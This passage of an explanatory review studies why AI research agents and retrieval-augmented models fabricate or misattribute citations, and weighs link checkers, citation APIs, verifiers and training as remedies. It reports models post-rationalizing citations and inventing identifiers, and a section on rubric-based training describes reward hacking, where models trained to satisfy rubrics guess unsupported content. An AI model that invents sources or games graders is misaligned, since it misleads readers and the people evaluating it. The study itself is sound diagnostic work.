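A model that would missort 10% of such a list should therefore write false statements at least about 20% of the time. This holds when false candidates far outnumber true ones, as they do with web addresses. A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays and most document numbers don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. An earlier paper on the same theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), opens with the example of article titles that don't exist.

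Results from real systems fit this account. Rao and colleagues found four search-augmented models whose dead links all seemed to be invented. In the biomedical benchmark *OpenBioRQ*, GLM-5.1 had a tool for searching the clinical trial registry but still made up trial identifiers, which it described as "based on training knowledge".

However, a model invents sources because it has no record to copy from or doesn't use the one it has, not because it writes one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce one word at a time, and a model can copy a long address perfectly if it's in its context. Token-by-token writing also doesn't explain why agents cite real sources for claims those sources don't support. *ReCite* (2026), which describes a citation tool for academic writing, treats the two problems separately. The tool takes references from academic databases to eliminate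 fabricated ones and uses other components to deal with misattribution.

An auditor can test the explanation by comparing every address in a report with the addresses the search tool returned. An exact match means the model could have copied the address, a near match suggests a copying error, and an address with no counterpart probably came from the model's parameters. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) already reports both sets of addresses for chat products. The developer can then have software, rather than the model, insert the links. If invented addresses disappear but the share of unsupported claims stays the same, the unsupported claims have a different cause.

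### An answer first, a citation afterwards

A model can answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany without reading anything. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model has two documents, one that names Berlin as the capital and one that praises the city's nightlife. The model may cite the first because it took the answer from there, or because the document agrees with an answer already in its parameters. It may even cite the second, whose only connection to the answer is the word "Berlin".

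Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also influenced what the model wrote. When a model gets an answer from somewhere else and then finds a source for it, that is "post-rationalization". Readers can't detect this when the source happens to support the answer.

Their experiment used Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents. For each question, the model received five passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, into a passage the model hadn't cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. A model that cites according to meaning should ignore the extra phrase. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when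 the first answer had cited it for something else.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would have cited the same passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control in a similar test of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The control matters most for passages that the first answer had already cited for something else. If any citation of such a passage counts, the model cited 79 to 90% of them after the change, down from 100% before.

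The relevant but uncited passages give a cleaner result. Adding the extra words led the model to cite them in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

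A few matching words can therefore determine which source the model cites. The answer may not have come from memory, though, because the model could have taken it from the Ledger article and then linked the wrong passage.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether models answer from memory. They replaced a value, such as a date, with a false one everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages, and asked the question again. An answer with the false value must have come from the passages, and one with the original value from the model's memory (its parameters). Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of those answers had a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

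Qwen2.5-7B also answered from memory more often when the dates were changed by more. It did so 4.6% of the time when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. An obviously wrong date, such as 1824 for a survey of rural libraries, is easy to reject, so the lower figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

An automatic support checker couldn't tell which answers came from memory. The paper says this is because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, but that can't be right for this experiment, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the value it gave, so a checker that compared dates properly would have caught them all. The explanation makes more sense for unaltered sources, where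 the cited page often does agree with the answer.

The main weakness of memory as an explanation for bad reports is that writing from memory does not always cause an error. If the model's parameters and the retrieved page contain the same fact, the reader gets a true claim and a source that supports it. The reader has a problem only when the two differ or when no retrieved page contains the fact.

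The same altered-value test can distinguish memory from other causes of error in a research agent. An agent that relies on memory gives the original value, which is no longer in any of its pages, while one that mixes up its pages gives a value from the wrong page. The rates may be quite different for agents because they run on much larger models. In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B, the largest Qwen model tested, gave the altered value but added the original and a note that the source looked wrong. Smaller models almost never did this.

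### Pages the agent never read in full

An agent that sees only a search snippet, a summary or an error message may not have all the details it needs to write a complete sentence, and the model can make up plausible ones.

Hirsch and colleagues compared the output of each agent inside open-source research systems with the material that agent had received. For snippets, they tested whether the full document supported the extracted passage. It didn't for 3.8% of the snippets in Nvidia's AI-Q and 6.4% in MS-Agent, so extracting a passage rarely makes it misleading. But this test can't detect what a later agent adds to an accurate snippet that is too short. That agent might guess a sample size or a date that the document gave in the next paragraph.

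The agents in *OpenBioRQ* also worked from truncated tool responses. The truncation could have contributed to their errors, but the results wouldn't show this because the benchmark doesn't include a comparison with agents that received the full responses.

Missing text can't fully explain why an agent invents a detail, because the agent could instead leave it out or report that the page didn't open. The notes that agents pass to one another don't seem to be the main cause either, at least in AI-Q. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced those notes with raw snippets and told the main agent not to use uncited information, the share of properly supported sentences rose by only 5%.

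A better test would use a fictional survey like Valmark's, published on a closed test website so that no model could have learned its results in training. The agent would receive the full page in some runs, only a snippet in others, and an error in the rest. If incomplete reading causes the wrong details, they should become more common as the agent sees less of the page, and restoring the full page should remove most of them. If they persist when the agent has the full page, something else is causing them.

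### Many pages in one context

Suppose the agent has opened Valmark's survey, the ministry bulletin on school libraries and a dozen articles about both. Its context holds several percentages, two or three starting years and many names. To write a correct sentence, the model has to choose the right percentage, year and name and cite the page they came from. A mistake produces a false claim made entirely of real details, such as a real percentage attributed to the wrong kind of library.

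Hirsch and colleagues found that mistakes were far more common in summaries of several documents than in summaries of one. Agents that summarised a single document made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, where one summary covered every document that a search returned, the figure was 62.0%. The fall in GPT-5.4's citation accuracy during longer searches also fits this explanation.

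However, the three systems differ in their models and instructions as well as in the number of documents. The count of mistakes also includes sentences with missing or incomplete citations, so it doesn't mean that 62% of the sentences mixed up facts.

Abbas and colleagues varied the number of passages while keeping the model the same. Going from one passage to ten made no clear difference to how often the model answered from memory. This is evidence against the idea that a crowded context makes models answer from memory, though research agents read far more than ten passages. Abbas and colleagues also didn't measure how often the model confused one passage with another.

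To test whether irrelevant pages confuse an agent, researchers could give it a fixed list of facts to report and then add pages with similar names and figures. If the agent confused them, the wrong figures in its report would match figures on the added pages. A figure that appears on none of the pages must have come from the model's parameters or from faulty arithmetic.

### When guessing earns points

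The fifth explanation is that developers reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who guess in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p$ for guessing and zero for abstaining, so guessing scores better on average whenever there is any chance of being right.

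When a model searches and doesn't find the answer, a guess still has a better expected score than admitting failure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has grading criteria that may still rank that response below a fair answer containing invented facts.

They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Guessing then has an expected score of

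$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, and with 90% it loses nine. At 75% the penalty should be three points, but the paper prints two, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.

The same reasoning applies to a research report. Suppose a rubric lists 20 facts about rural libraries and gives one point for each correct one. The agent has found 12 of them and could guess a plausible figure for each of the other eight, with a 25% chance of being right each time. Guessing all eight would raise its score from 12 to 14 on average, but it would also put an average of six false figures in the report. A penalty of a third of a point for each false figure would cancel the gain, and with a larger penalty the agent would score better by leaving the gaps.

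In that example, the grader has the correct figures. A rubric that only checks whether the report "gives figures for opening hours" is worse, because a false figure gets the same credit as a true one. All eight guesses would get full marks, and the report would score 20.

A penalty also depends on the grader noticing the errors. With a one-point penalty, an agent should stay silent when it is less than 50% confident. But if the grader accepts half of all false figures as correct, the expected score for a guess becomes

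$$p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = p$$

Guessing would then raise the expected score at any confidence above zero, as it did without a penalty. Reports are especially vulnerable to this because a model judge may have to check hundreds of claims without an answer key.

### Do models trained on rubrics become less accurate?

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model by rewarding it for satisfying rubrics, then had model judges compare its medical answers with the original model's. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubrics preferred the original on 78.4%.

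*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that about 90% of the rubrics' weight in this experiment was on things an answer should contain, and that the share of those items the model included rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The answers became more complete and less accurate, which is close to what the guessing argument predicts. But model judges scored the accuracy, and their scores may partly reflect the extra length. The model was also answering medical questions, not searching the web and writing cited reports. No equivalent experiment appears to have been done on a deep research agent.

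Khan and Bhuyan's study examines models closer to such an agent, but tests a different kind of reward. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had built from it by rewarding correct final answers. Two of the agents followed the planted words about as often as the original model, and the third, R-Search, did so slightly more often on all four sets of questions. Rewarding correct answers therefore didn't noticeably improve the citations. The original model already had this fault, so such rewards aren't needed to produce it. The researchers switched off the agents' own searches, and could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points. They also didn't test whether the agents guessed more.

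Incentives also explain some of the errors poorly. They can explain why a model makes up a figure it doesn't have, but not why it links to the wrong page when the right one is in its notes, since the correct link would usually score at least as well.

A direct test would train two copies of one agent on the same questions and pages. One rubric would reward the presence of specific figures, and the other would also subtract points for unsupported ones. If incentives are the cause, the agent trained on the first rubric should write more unsupported claims, mainly where the pages leave gaps. The test could follow the design of *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which Wang, Hao and colleagues build a known bias into the judge and observe when the model in training begins to exploit it. It could also use a measure from *Rubric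 Dropout* (2026), the gap between the training reward and a separate assessment of quality.

### Real identifiers that lead to the wrong paper

*OpenBioRQ* can be used to compare some of these explanations in agents with working search tools. It contains 12,553 unresolved biomedical questions. An agent can use ten tools, including searches of PubMed and a trial registry, for up to ten rounds. The questions have no answer key, so an agent can't do well just by reproducing an expected source.

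The citation audit covers three open models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Of their 4,863 citations, about 35, or 0.7%, had an identifier that didn't exist. The two judges read only titles and abstracts, and found no support for 15.9% and 10.6% of the citations to real papers. A check of 149 citations against the full text found no support for 16.1%. In a sample of 50, a person without medical training marked six papers as wrong, while the two judges had marked 18 and 11. The judges may have been too strict, or the person may have accepted papers that were merely on the right topic.

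The benchmark also graded answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the audit didn't cover their citations. The 15.9% rate therefore doesn't include the models behind the best-known commercial agents.

In one answer, a model named the right COVID-19 vaccine trial and gave a roughly correct effectiveness of about 91%. But the PubMed ID it cited belongs to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine.

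This example makes the 0.7% less reassuring. PubMed numbers its records almost consecutively, so a made-up number in the usual range will probably belong to a real paper. Trial registry numbers have far more gaps, so a made-up one usually won't match any trial. That could be why GLM-5.1's nonexistent identifiers were mostly trial numbers. The published rates imply that GLM-5.1 produced roughly two thirds of the 35 nonexistent identifiers, although it wrote only about 3% of the citations. An existence check would miss most PubMed numbers that a model invented in the same way.

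A language model wrote the benchmark's reference answers, and they show the same pattern. Nearly all of their PubMed IDs exist, but about 74% lead to papers that don't support the claim they are cited for.

Identifiers written from memory could therefore explain many of the wrong papers as well as the nonexistent ones. A wrong paper's subject should help show how the error arose, because a made-up number leads to a paper on a more or less random topic, whereas a citation chosen for its resemblance to the sentence leads to one on the same topic. *OpenBioRQ* includes clear cases of unrelated papers, such as one on environmental chemistry that an agent cited for a claim about myeloma, a blood cancer. Reading the titles would be enough to count these cases.

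### What happened when agents stopped searching?

On 525 questions from lists of research priorities, which were harder than most of the benchmark, GLM-5.1 made no tool calls 65% of the time, DeepSeek-V4 62%, and Qwen3.6 only 22%. *OpenBioRQ* calls this "agentic collapse", and it looks like strong evidence that agents fall back on memory when a question is difficult.

But GLM-5.1 made no real attempt to answer 69% of these questions, and DeepSeek-V4 made none on 62%, so much of the collapse was probably refusal rather than fabrication.

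A broader set of 1,969 questions gives better evidence of answering from memory. DeepSeek-V4 failed to attempt only 0.8% of them but used no tools on 31.3%, so it must have answered at least 30% without searching, although it could have searched. The number of those answers that had citations is missing, and it matters because any identifiers in them would have come from the model's parameters.

It isn't clear why the agents stopped searching. *OpenBioRQ* suggests that they stop more often in fields where the databases return few results, but that can't explain why an agent would never search at all.

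Taking away the tools made little difference to the scores. On the 657 hardest questions, GLM-5.1's success rate was 26.6% with tools and 30.8% without. GPT-5.5's was 66.7% with tools and 60.8% without. The paper concludes that tools gave no measurable advantage, which seems too strong for GPT-5.5, since chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. Still, both models could earn most of their points without searching. If developers trained agents on rubrics like these, the agents would have little incentive to search, even though the rubrics include criteria that reward real evidence and penalize fabrication.

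*OpenBioRQ* favours the two explanations based on memory, in which the model writes an identifier from its parameters or finds a citation for an answer it already has. It offers less support for the idea that agents cite wrong papers because they are guessing. If agents did this mainly when they lacked evidence, wrong papers would be more common in poorly supported answers, but the audit found no clear link between the two. The benchmark provides little evidence about the effect of long contexts because it didn't vary how much the agents read.

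The errors in AI-Q's reports seem to have a different mix of causes. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of them to the main agent, which assembles the final text. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its material didn't support. In the rest, about 58% of all the errors in the reports, the material did support the statement, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the agent had relied on a note without a source. The agent had the information in those cases but lost the connection to its source, so the errors can be explained without memory or guessing.

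## What reduces the errors, and by how much?

Automatic link checking can remove nearly all confirmed dead links, and software that copies citations from stored documents can prevent invented URLs. Neither ensures that the source supports the claim. Automatic verifiers catch some unsupported citations, but they disagree about which ones to flag, and they easily miss citations to pages that are on the right subject but don't contain the claim. Readers are most likely to encounter this last error, so anyone who relies on a report still has to check its main claims.

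### Letting a model check its own links

Rao and colleagues wrote a short program called urlhealth that automates the archive check from their audit. It labels each address as live, dead (missing but archived), likely hallucinated (missing, with no archived copy) or unknown (refusals, timeouts and other unclear responses).

Three search-augmented models were each given this program as a tool and asked 435 ExpertQA questions. The models could check the web addresses they wanted to cite and replace bad ones over several rounds. In the table, "broken" means dead or likely hallucinated.

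| Model | Broken without the tool | Broken with the tool | Unknown with the tool | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% | 4.1 |

The unknown links probably include more dead links than the tool confirmed. When the researchers used a full browser to open a sample of unknown links from their main test, 8.5% to 13.5% were dead, depending on the model. If the same rate holds here, the unknown links add about 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points to the share of links that are dead.

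The paper also gives a figure for GPT-5.1 that seems to contradict the earlier 0.6%. With the tool, 1.8% of its addresses were likely hallucinated and another 0.6% were dead, a total of 2.4%. Most likely, the 2.4% covers every address the model proposed while working, and the earlier 0.6% covers its final answers. Gemini's numbers fit this explanation, with 0.7% of proposed addresses broken and 0.1% of those in final answers. Claude's numbers don't fit, because its share would rise from 0.5% of proposed addresses to 0.8% of those in final answers, and the paper doesn't explain why.

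This reading also makes it less likely that self-correction explains the whole fall from 16.0%. If only 2.4% of the addresses GPT-5.1 proposed were broken, it had few to correct, unless it had already checked addresses before proposing them. The researchers may also have counted different sets of addresses with and without the tool. In their main test on these questions, they took the addresses from the lists of pages that the search tools returned, about 46 per question for GPT-5.1. With urlhealth, the model proposed only about 11 per question. If the 16.0% comes from those lists, part of the improvement comes from comparing all the pages the search returned with the few the model chose to cite.

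The experiment is good evidence that a capable model with a link checker delivers few confirmed broken links. The paper's claim of a 6- to 79-fold reduction is much less certain.

The link checker helped a weaker model less. In a preliminary test, 7.5% of the links in GPT-5 nano's final answers were still not live. The model called the checker but kept proposing addresses it had flagged, and 48 hallucinated addresses remained through up to 14 rounds of correction. A developer could avoid this by having the software delete flagged links instead of relying on the model to act on the warning. The sentence would then have no citation, but the reader could at least see that.

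Replacing a dead link can leave the reader worse off. Suppose an agent learns that its link to Valmark's survey is dead and swaps it for a working page about rural libraries that doesn't mention the 38%. The share of broken links falls, but the claim still has no support, and the reader no longer has a dead link as a warning. Rao and colleagues measured only whether the links loaded, so their results can't rule this out. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked, but fewer than half of its cited claims passed the fact check.

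### Citations bound to a passage

A developer can prevent invented addresses more directly by having software insert the citations. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* advises developers to define what the model may cite and to validate each citation before the user sees it. A program can then reject any identifier that doesn't match a permitted source.

Anthropic goes further with a feature, launched for developers in January 2025, that ties each citation to a passage. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic’s new Citations API*, noted that it takes "quite a bit of assembly" to get value from it. According to the feature's documentation, *Citations*, the developer supplies documents and the software splits them into sentences. As the model writes its answer, it uses a fixed internal format to mark the sentences that support each part. The software converts these marks into the exact text of the sentences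 and their location, such as a page number in a PDF.

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* guaranteed "valid pointers to the provided documents". The November version omits that promise but describes the same mechanism. The software copies the cited text, so that text is real, but the model can still put invented words in quotation marks in the answer. A developer who wants to prevent that has to compare the quotations in the answer with the cited text.

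The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the passage supports the claim. If Valmark's survey contains the sentence "38% of the branches that replied had shortened their hours", the model can still cite it for a claim about all rural libraries. In the clinical test in *Verifiable by Construction*, even word-for-word quotations often didn't fully support the claims they were cited for.

The model can cite only a document's main text, not the title or background details that developers can add. If the author's name and the year appear only in those extra fields, no cited passage can confirm them, and the model could still attach the wrong name to the right finding. The model also can't cite scanned pages without extractable text. Anthropic doesn't guarantee a citation for each value that the model extracts from a document, and a prompt that asks only for structured data may produce few citations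 or none.

The published results come from Anthropic and its customers. Anthropic (2025) reported in its launch announcement that the feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most developers' own systems. Endex, which makes software for financial firms, said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0% and that references per response rose by 20%. A fall to zero is plausible for invented sources, because the feature can only point to real documents. But Endex's figure combines invented sources with formatting problems, and neither result measures how often the cited passage supports the claim.

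### A separate pass for citations

Another option is to have a separate agent add the citations. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes this design for Claude's research feature. A lead agent plans the work and sends several other agents to search. Once the lead agent has enough material, a "CitationAgent" reads the documents and the report and identifies where each citation belongs.

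Anthropic says this "ensures all claims are properly attributed to their sources", but its post gives no error rate to support that. The company had a model judge score citation accuracy during development but didn't publish the results.

A citation pass, in which a second agent searches all the documents for missing sources, could help with one of the most common faults in Nvidia's AI-Q, where the agent had the right information but lost track of which source it came from. However, the second agent can't find support for a figure that the writing model made up, and it can't remove the figure if it is only allowed to add links.

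The best available comparison suggests that when a system adds citations makes little difference on its own. According to Rao and colleagues, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared models that cite while writing with systems that add citations afterwards. Human evaluators found hallucination rates of 41% and 37%, respectively.

Anthropic also recommends preventing information loss earlier in the process. Its search agents can save their results to files and pass on a short reference, so the lead agent doesn't have to rewrite everything. This should reduce copying errors, but the company doesn't say by how much. Hirsch and colleagues found that replacing rewritten notes with raw snippets helped AI-Q only slightly.

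### What automatic verifiers catch

Some verifiers check whether a reference exists, while others check whether it supports a claim, so their accuracy figures aren't interchangeable.

CiteAudit (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) checks for fabricated references. According to Rao and colleagues, it correctly classified 97% of computer-generated test cases and 90% of real ones. Even at 90% accuracy, most flags can be false alarms. Suppose 30 of 1,000 references are invented, and the tool is right 90% of the time about both real and invented ones. It flags 27 invented references and 97 real ones, so nearly four out of five flags are wrong. The tool is still useful because a person then has to look up only 124 references instead of 1,000, but a flag alone doesn't justify deleting a reference.

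*CiteGuard* (2025) describes an agent that reads a passage from a scientific paper with the citation removed and searches for the paper it cited. The agent found that paper up to 68.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for people. The test doesn't measure whether a cited paper supports the passage, so the result doesn't mean that CiteGuard judges citations as well as people do. Several papers may support the same statement, and the one the original author cited may not support it at all.

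Verifiers also catch miscitations more accurately when they can read the full text of the cited paper. Rao and colleagues describe a test by Li and colleagues (2026) with 6,350 known miscitations, in which a verifier's accuracy was nearly perfect when it could open the paper but 66 to 80% when the paper was behind a paywall.

### Why verifiers disagree about support

In the most informative test of support verifiers, Goo, Kim and colleagues ran five of them on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had already labelled (*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, 2026).

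| Verifier | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

GPT-4o caught far more of the unsupported claims than AttrScore, a small model trained for this task, but it also rejected more than half of the supported ones. Most of this difference comes from how strictly each verifier judges claims. Three of the verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no. When the researchers adjusted the cut-offs so that these three caught the same share of unsupported claims, the three also rejected about the same number of supported ones.

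These error rates don't apply directly to reports. DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of the supported claims in this test but flagged at most 18% of all citations in answers from research systems, so the test claims must have been much harder for it. The most lenient verifier flagged about 3% of the citations in those answers. A company could therefore report an unsupported rate of 3% or 18% for the same text, depending on which verifier it chose.

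The verifiers also flag different citations. When one verifier flagged citations in a sample of 300 cited sentences, another marked 60% to 80% of them as supported. A majority vote wouldn't settle which verifier is right, because several can make the same mistake. Goo and colleagues instead use human labels to set the cut-off.

Suppose people have identified 99 unsupported citations. The verifier scores each of them, and the researcher sorts the scores from lowest to highest, where a low score means little support. The cut-off is the 90th score, and the verifier flags every new citation that scores at or below it. If a new unsupported citation resembles the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the verifier flags it at least 90% of the time. In general, with $n$ labelled citations and a tolerated miss rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the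 $k$-th lowest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

When the new citations were like those used to set the cut-off, the verifier caught 90% of the unsupported ones, as intended. With this cut-off, people would have to review about 3% of the citations from the research system OpenScholar and 6% of those from another, PaperQA2.

However, the unsupported examples were easy to recognise, because the researchers had paired each claim with an unrelated part of the same paper. On a different set, where the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim, the same cut-off caught only 37% of the errors. Setting the cut-off on harder examples can restore the 90% guarantee, but the verifier then flags more good citations too. Deep research agents mostly make the harder kind of mistake, so a developer should set the cut-off using real errors from the agent's own reports.

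Flagged citations are also hard to repair. Goo and colleagues had a program search the other retrieved passages for a better source. In a test where a supporting passage always existed, simple word matching ranked it first 69% of the time. But in the research systems' real answers, most of the flagged claims had no support in any retrieved passage. In those cases, the agent has to search again or drop the claim.

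A support verifier compares claims with passages, so it also doesn't check the names and dates in a reference list. Rao and colleagues credit CiteAudit to Yuan and others, as do Onweller and colleagues, but the reference list in Goo and colleagues' paper names Kaize Shi as CiteAudit's first author and omits Yuan. At least one of these papers probably has the authors wrong.

### Training models to cite, or to admit gaps

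Training can improve citations more than these after-the-fact repairs, at least under controlled conditions. Rao and colleagues summarise several attempts from 2024. Most use citation F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of citations that support their statement with the share of statements that are fully supported.

Aly and colleagues fine-tuned a model using a second model to check whether its statements were consistent with the sources. This raised citation F1 by 34 points compared with giving the model examples in its prompt. Ye and colleagues trained models to spot their own unsupported statements and search for more evidence, which raised the share of supported statements by 16 to 37 points over prompting. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on long documents with sentence-level citations. It scored 72.0, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o.

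All three used fixed collections of documents, so the models didn't have to deal with paywalls, dead pages or dozens of rounds of searching. The results are good evidence that developers can train models to cite better, but weak evidence of how much a current research agent would improve. The choice of reward also matters, since Khan and Bhuyan found that search agents trained only to give correct final answers cited no better than the model they were built from.

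Training a model to leave out claims it can't support can also make it leave out claims it could support, and citation accuracy doesn't measure that loss. Suppose a report contains 40 claims, 28 of them (70%) supported. After training, the agent withholds 12 claims, 8 unsupported and 4 supported. Now 24 of the remaining 28 claims are supported, so accuracy rises to 86%, but the reader has lost four useful facts. An agent could raise its accuracy further by writing only what is obvious.

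Whether the trade is worth it depends on the reader. Someone checking drug interactions may prefer the shorter report, while someone looking for leads may want all 40 claims with the doubtful ones marked. A developer should therefore publish the number of supported claims before and after training along with the accuracy. It also helps if the agent notes what it left out, such as "the search found no figure for 2024", so the reader knows where to look.

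### What a reader can do

A reader can estimate how bad a report is by checking a random sample of its citations. If a share $b$ of the citations is bad, the probability that a sample of $n$ contains at least one bad citation is

$$1 - (1-b)^n$$

With 10% bad, checking 10 gives $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. To reach 90%, the reader has to check 22.

| Share of bad citations | Check 5 | Check 10 | Check 22 |
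|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 68% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 90% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

The formula assumes a long report and independent errors. If a report has only 50 citations and five are bad, checking 10 gives a 69% chance of finding at least one bad citation. If the errors cluster in one section, a reader who checks only the introduction may miss them all, so the sample has to come from the whole report.

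A reader who checks ten citations and finds them all good can rule out a very high error rate in the report, but not a moderate one. Even if 26% of the citations were bad, ten chosen at random would all be good about 5% of the time.

Random checks are also an inefficient way to protect a decision. Suppose the library report has 60 cited claims and recommends more funding for rural branches because of three of them: the 38% figure, a cost estimate and a claim that visits rise when opening hours do. Errors in the other 57 may be embarrassing, but they don't change the decision. A random sample of 10 claims has a 43% chance of including any of the three and only a 0.4% chance of including all of them. Checking just those three takes less than a third of the work. If each has a 10% chance of being unsupported, there is a 27% chance that at least one is, and the recommendation may then no longer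 be justified.

A reader can find the claims that a report's conclusion depends on by asking, for each claim, whether the conclusion would still hold if that claim were false. Many claims will be background that the conclusion doesn't depend on. The conclusion may also depend on a claim without a link, which a sample of citations would not include.

Readers can check each important claim by opening the source, finding the passage, and comparing the number, the year and the group it describes, since a page on the right subject may still not support the claim. If the report quotes somebody, searching for the exact words is quicker than reading the whole page. If the link is dead, an archived copy may show whether the page ever existed. Readers who know some Python can test a whole list of addresses with *urlhealth*, a package from the public software library PyPI, and spend their time reading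 the pages that load.

When the source supports the claim, the reader still has to decide whether the source is right. A figure that a decision depends on is worth tracing to the original study and checking against a second source that didn't copy from the first. If the key claim is that something doesn't exist, the reader needs to run a new search, preferably in a different database and with different words.
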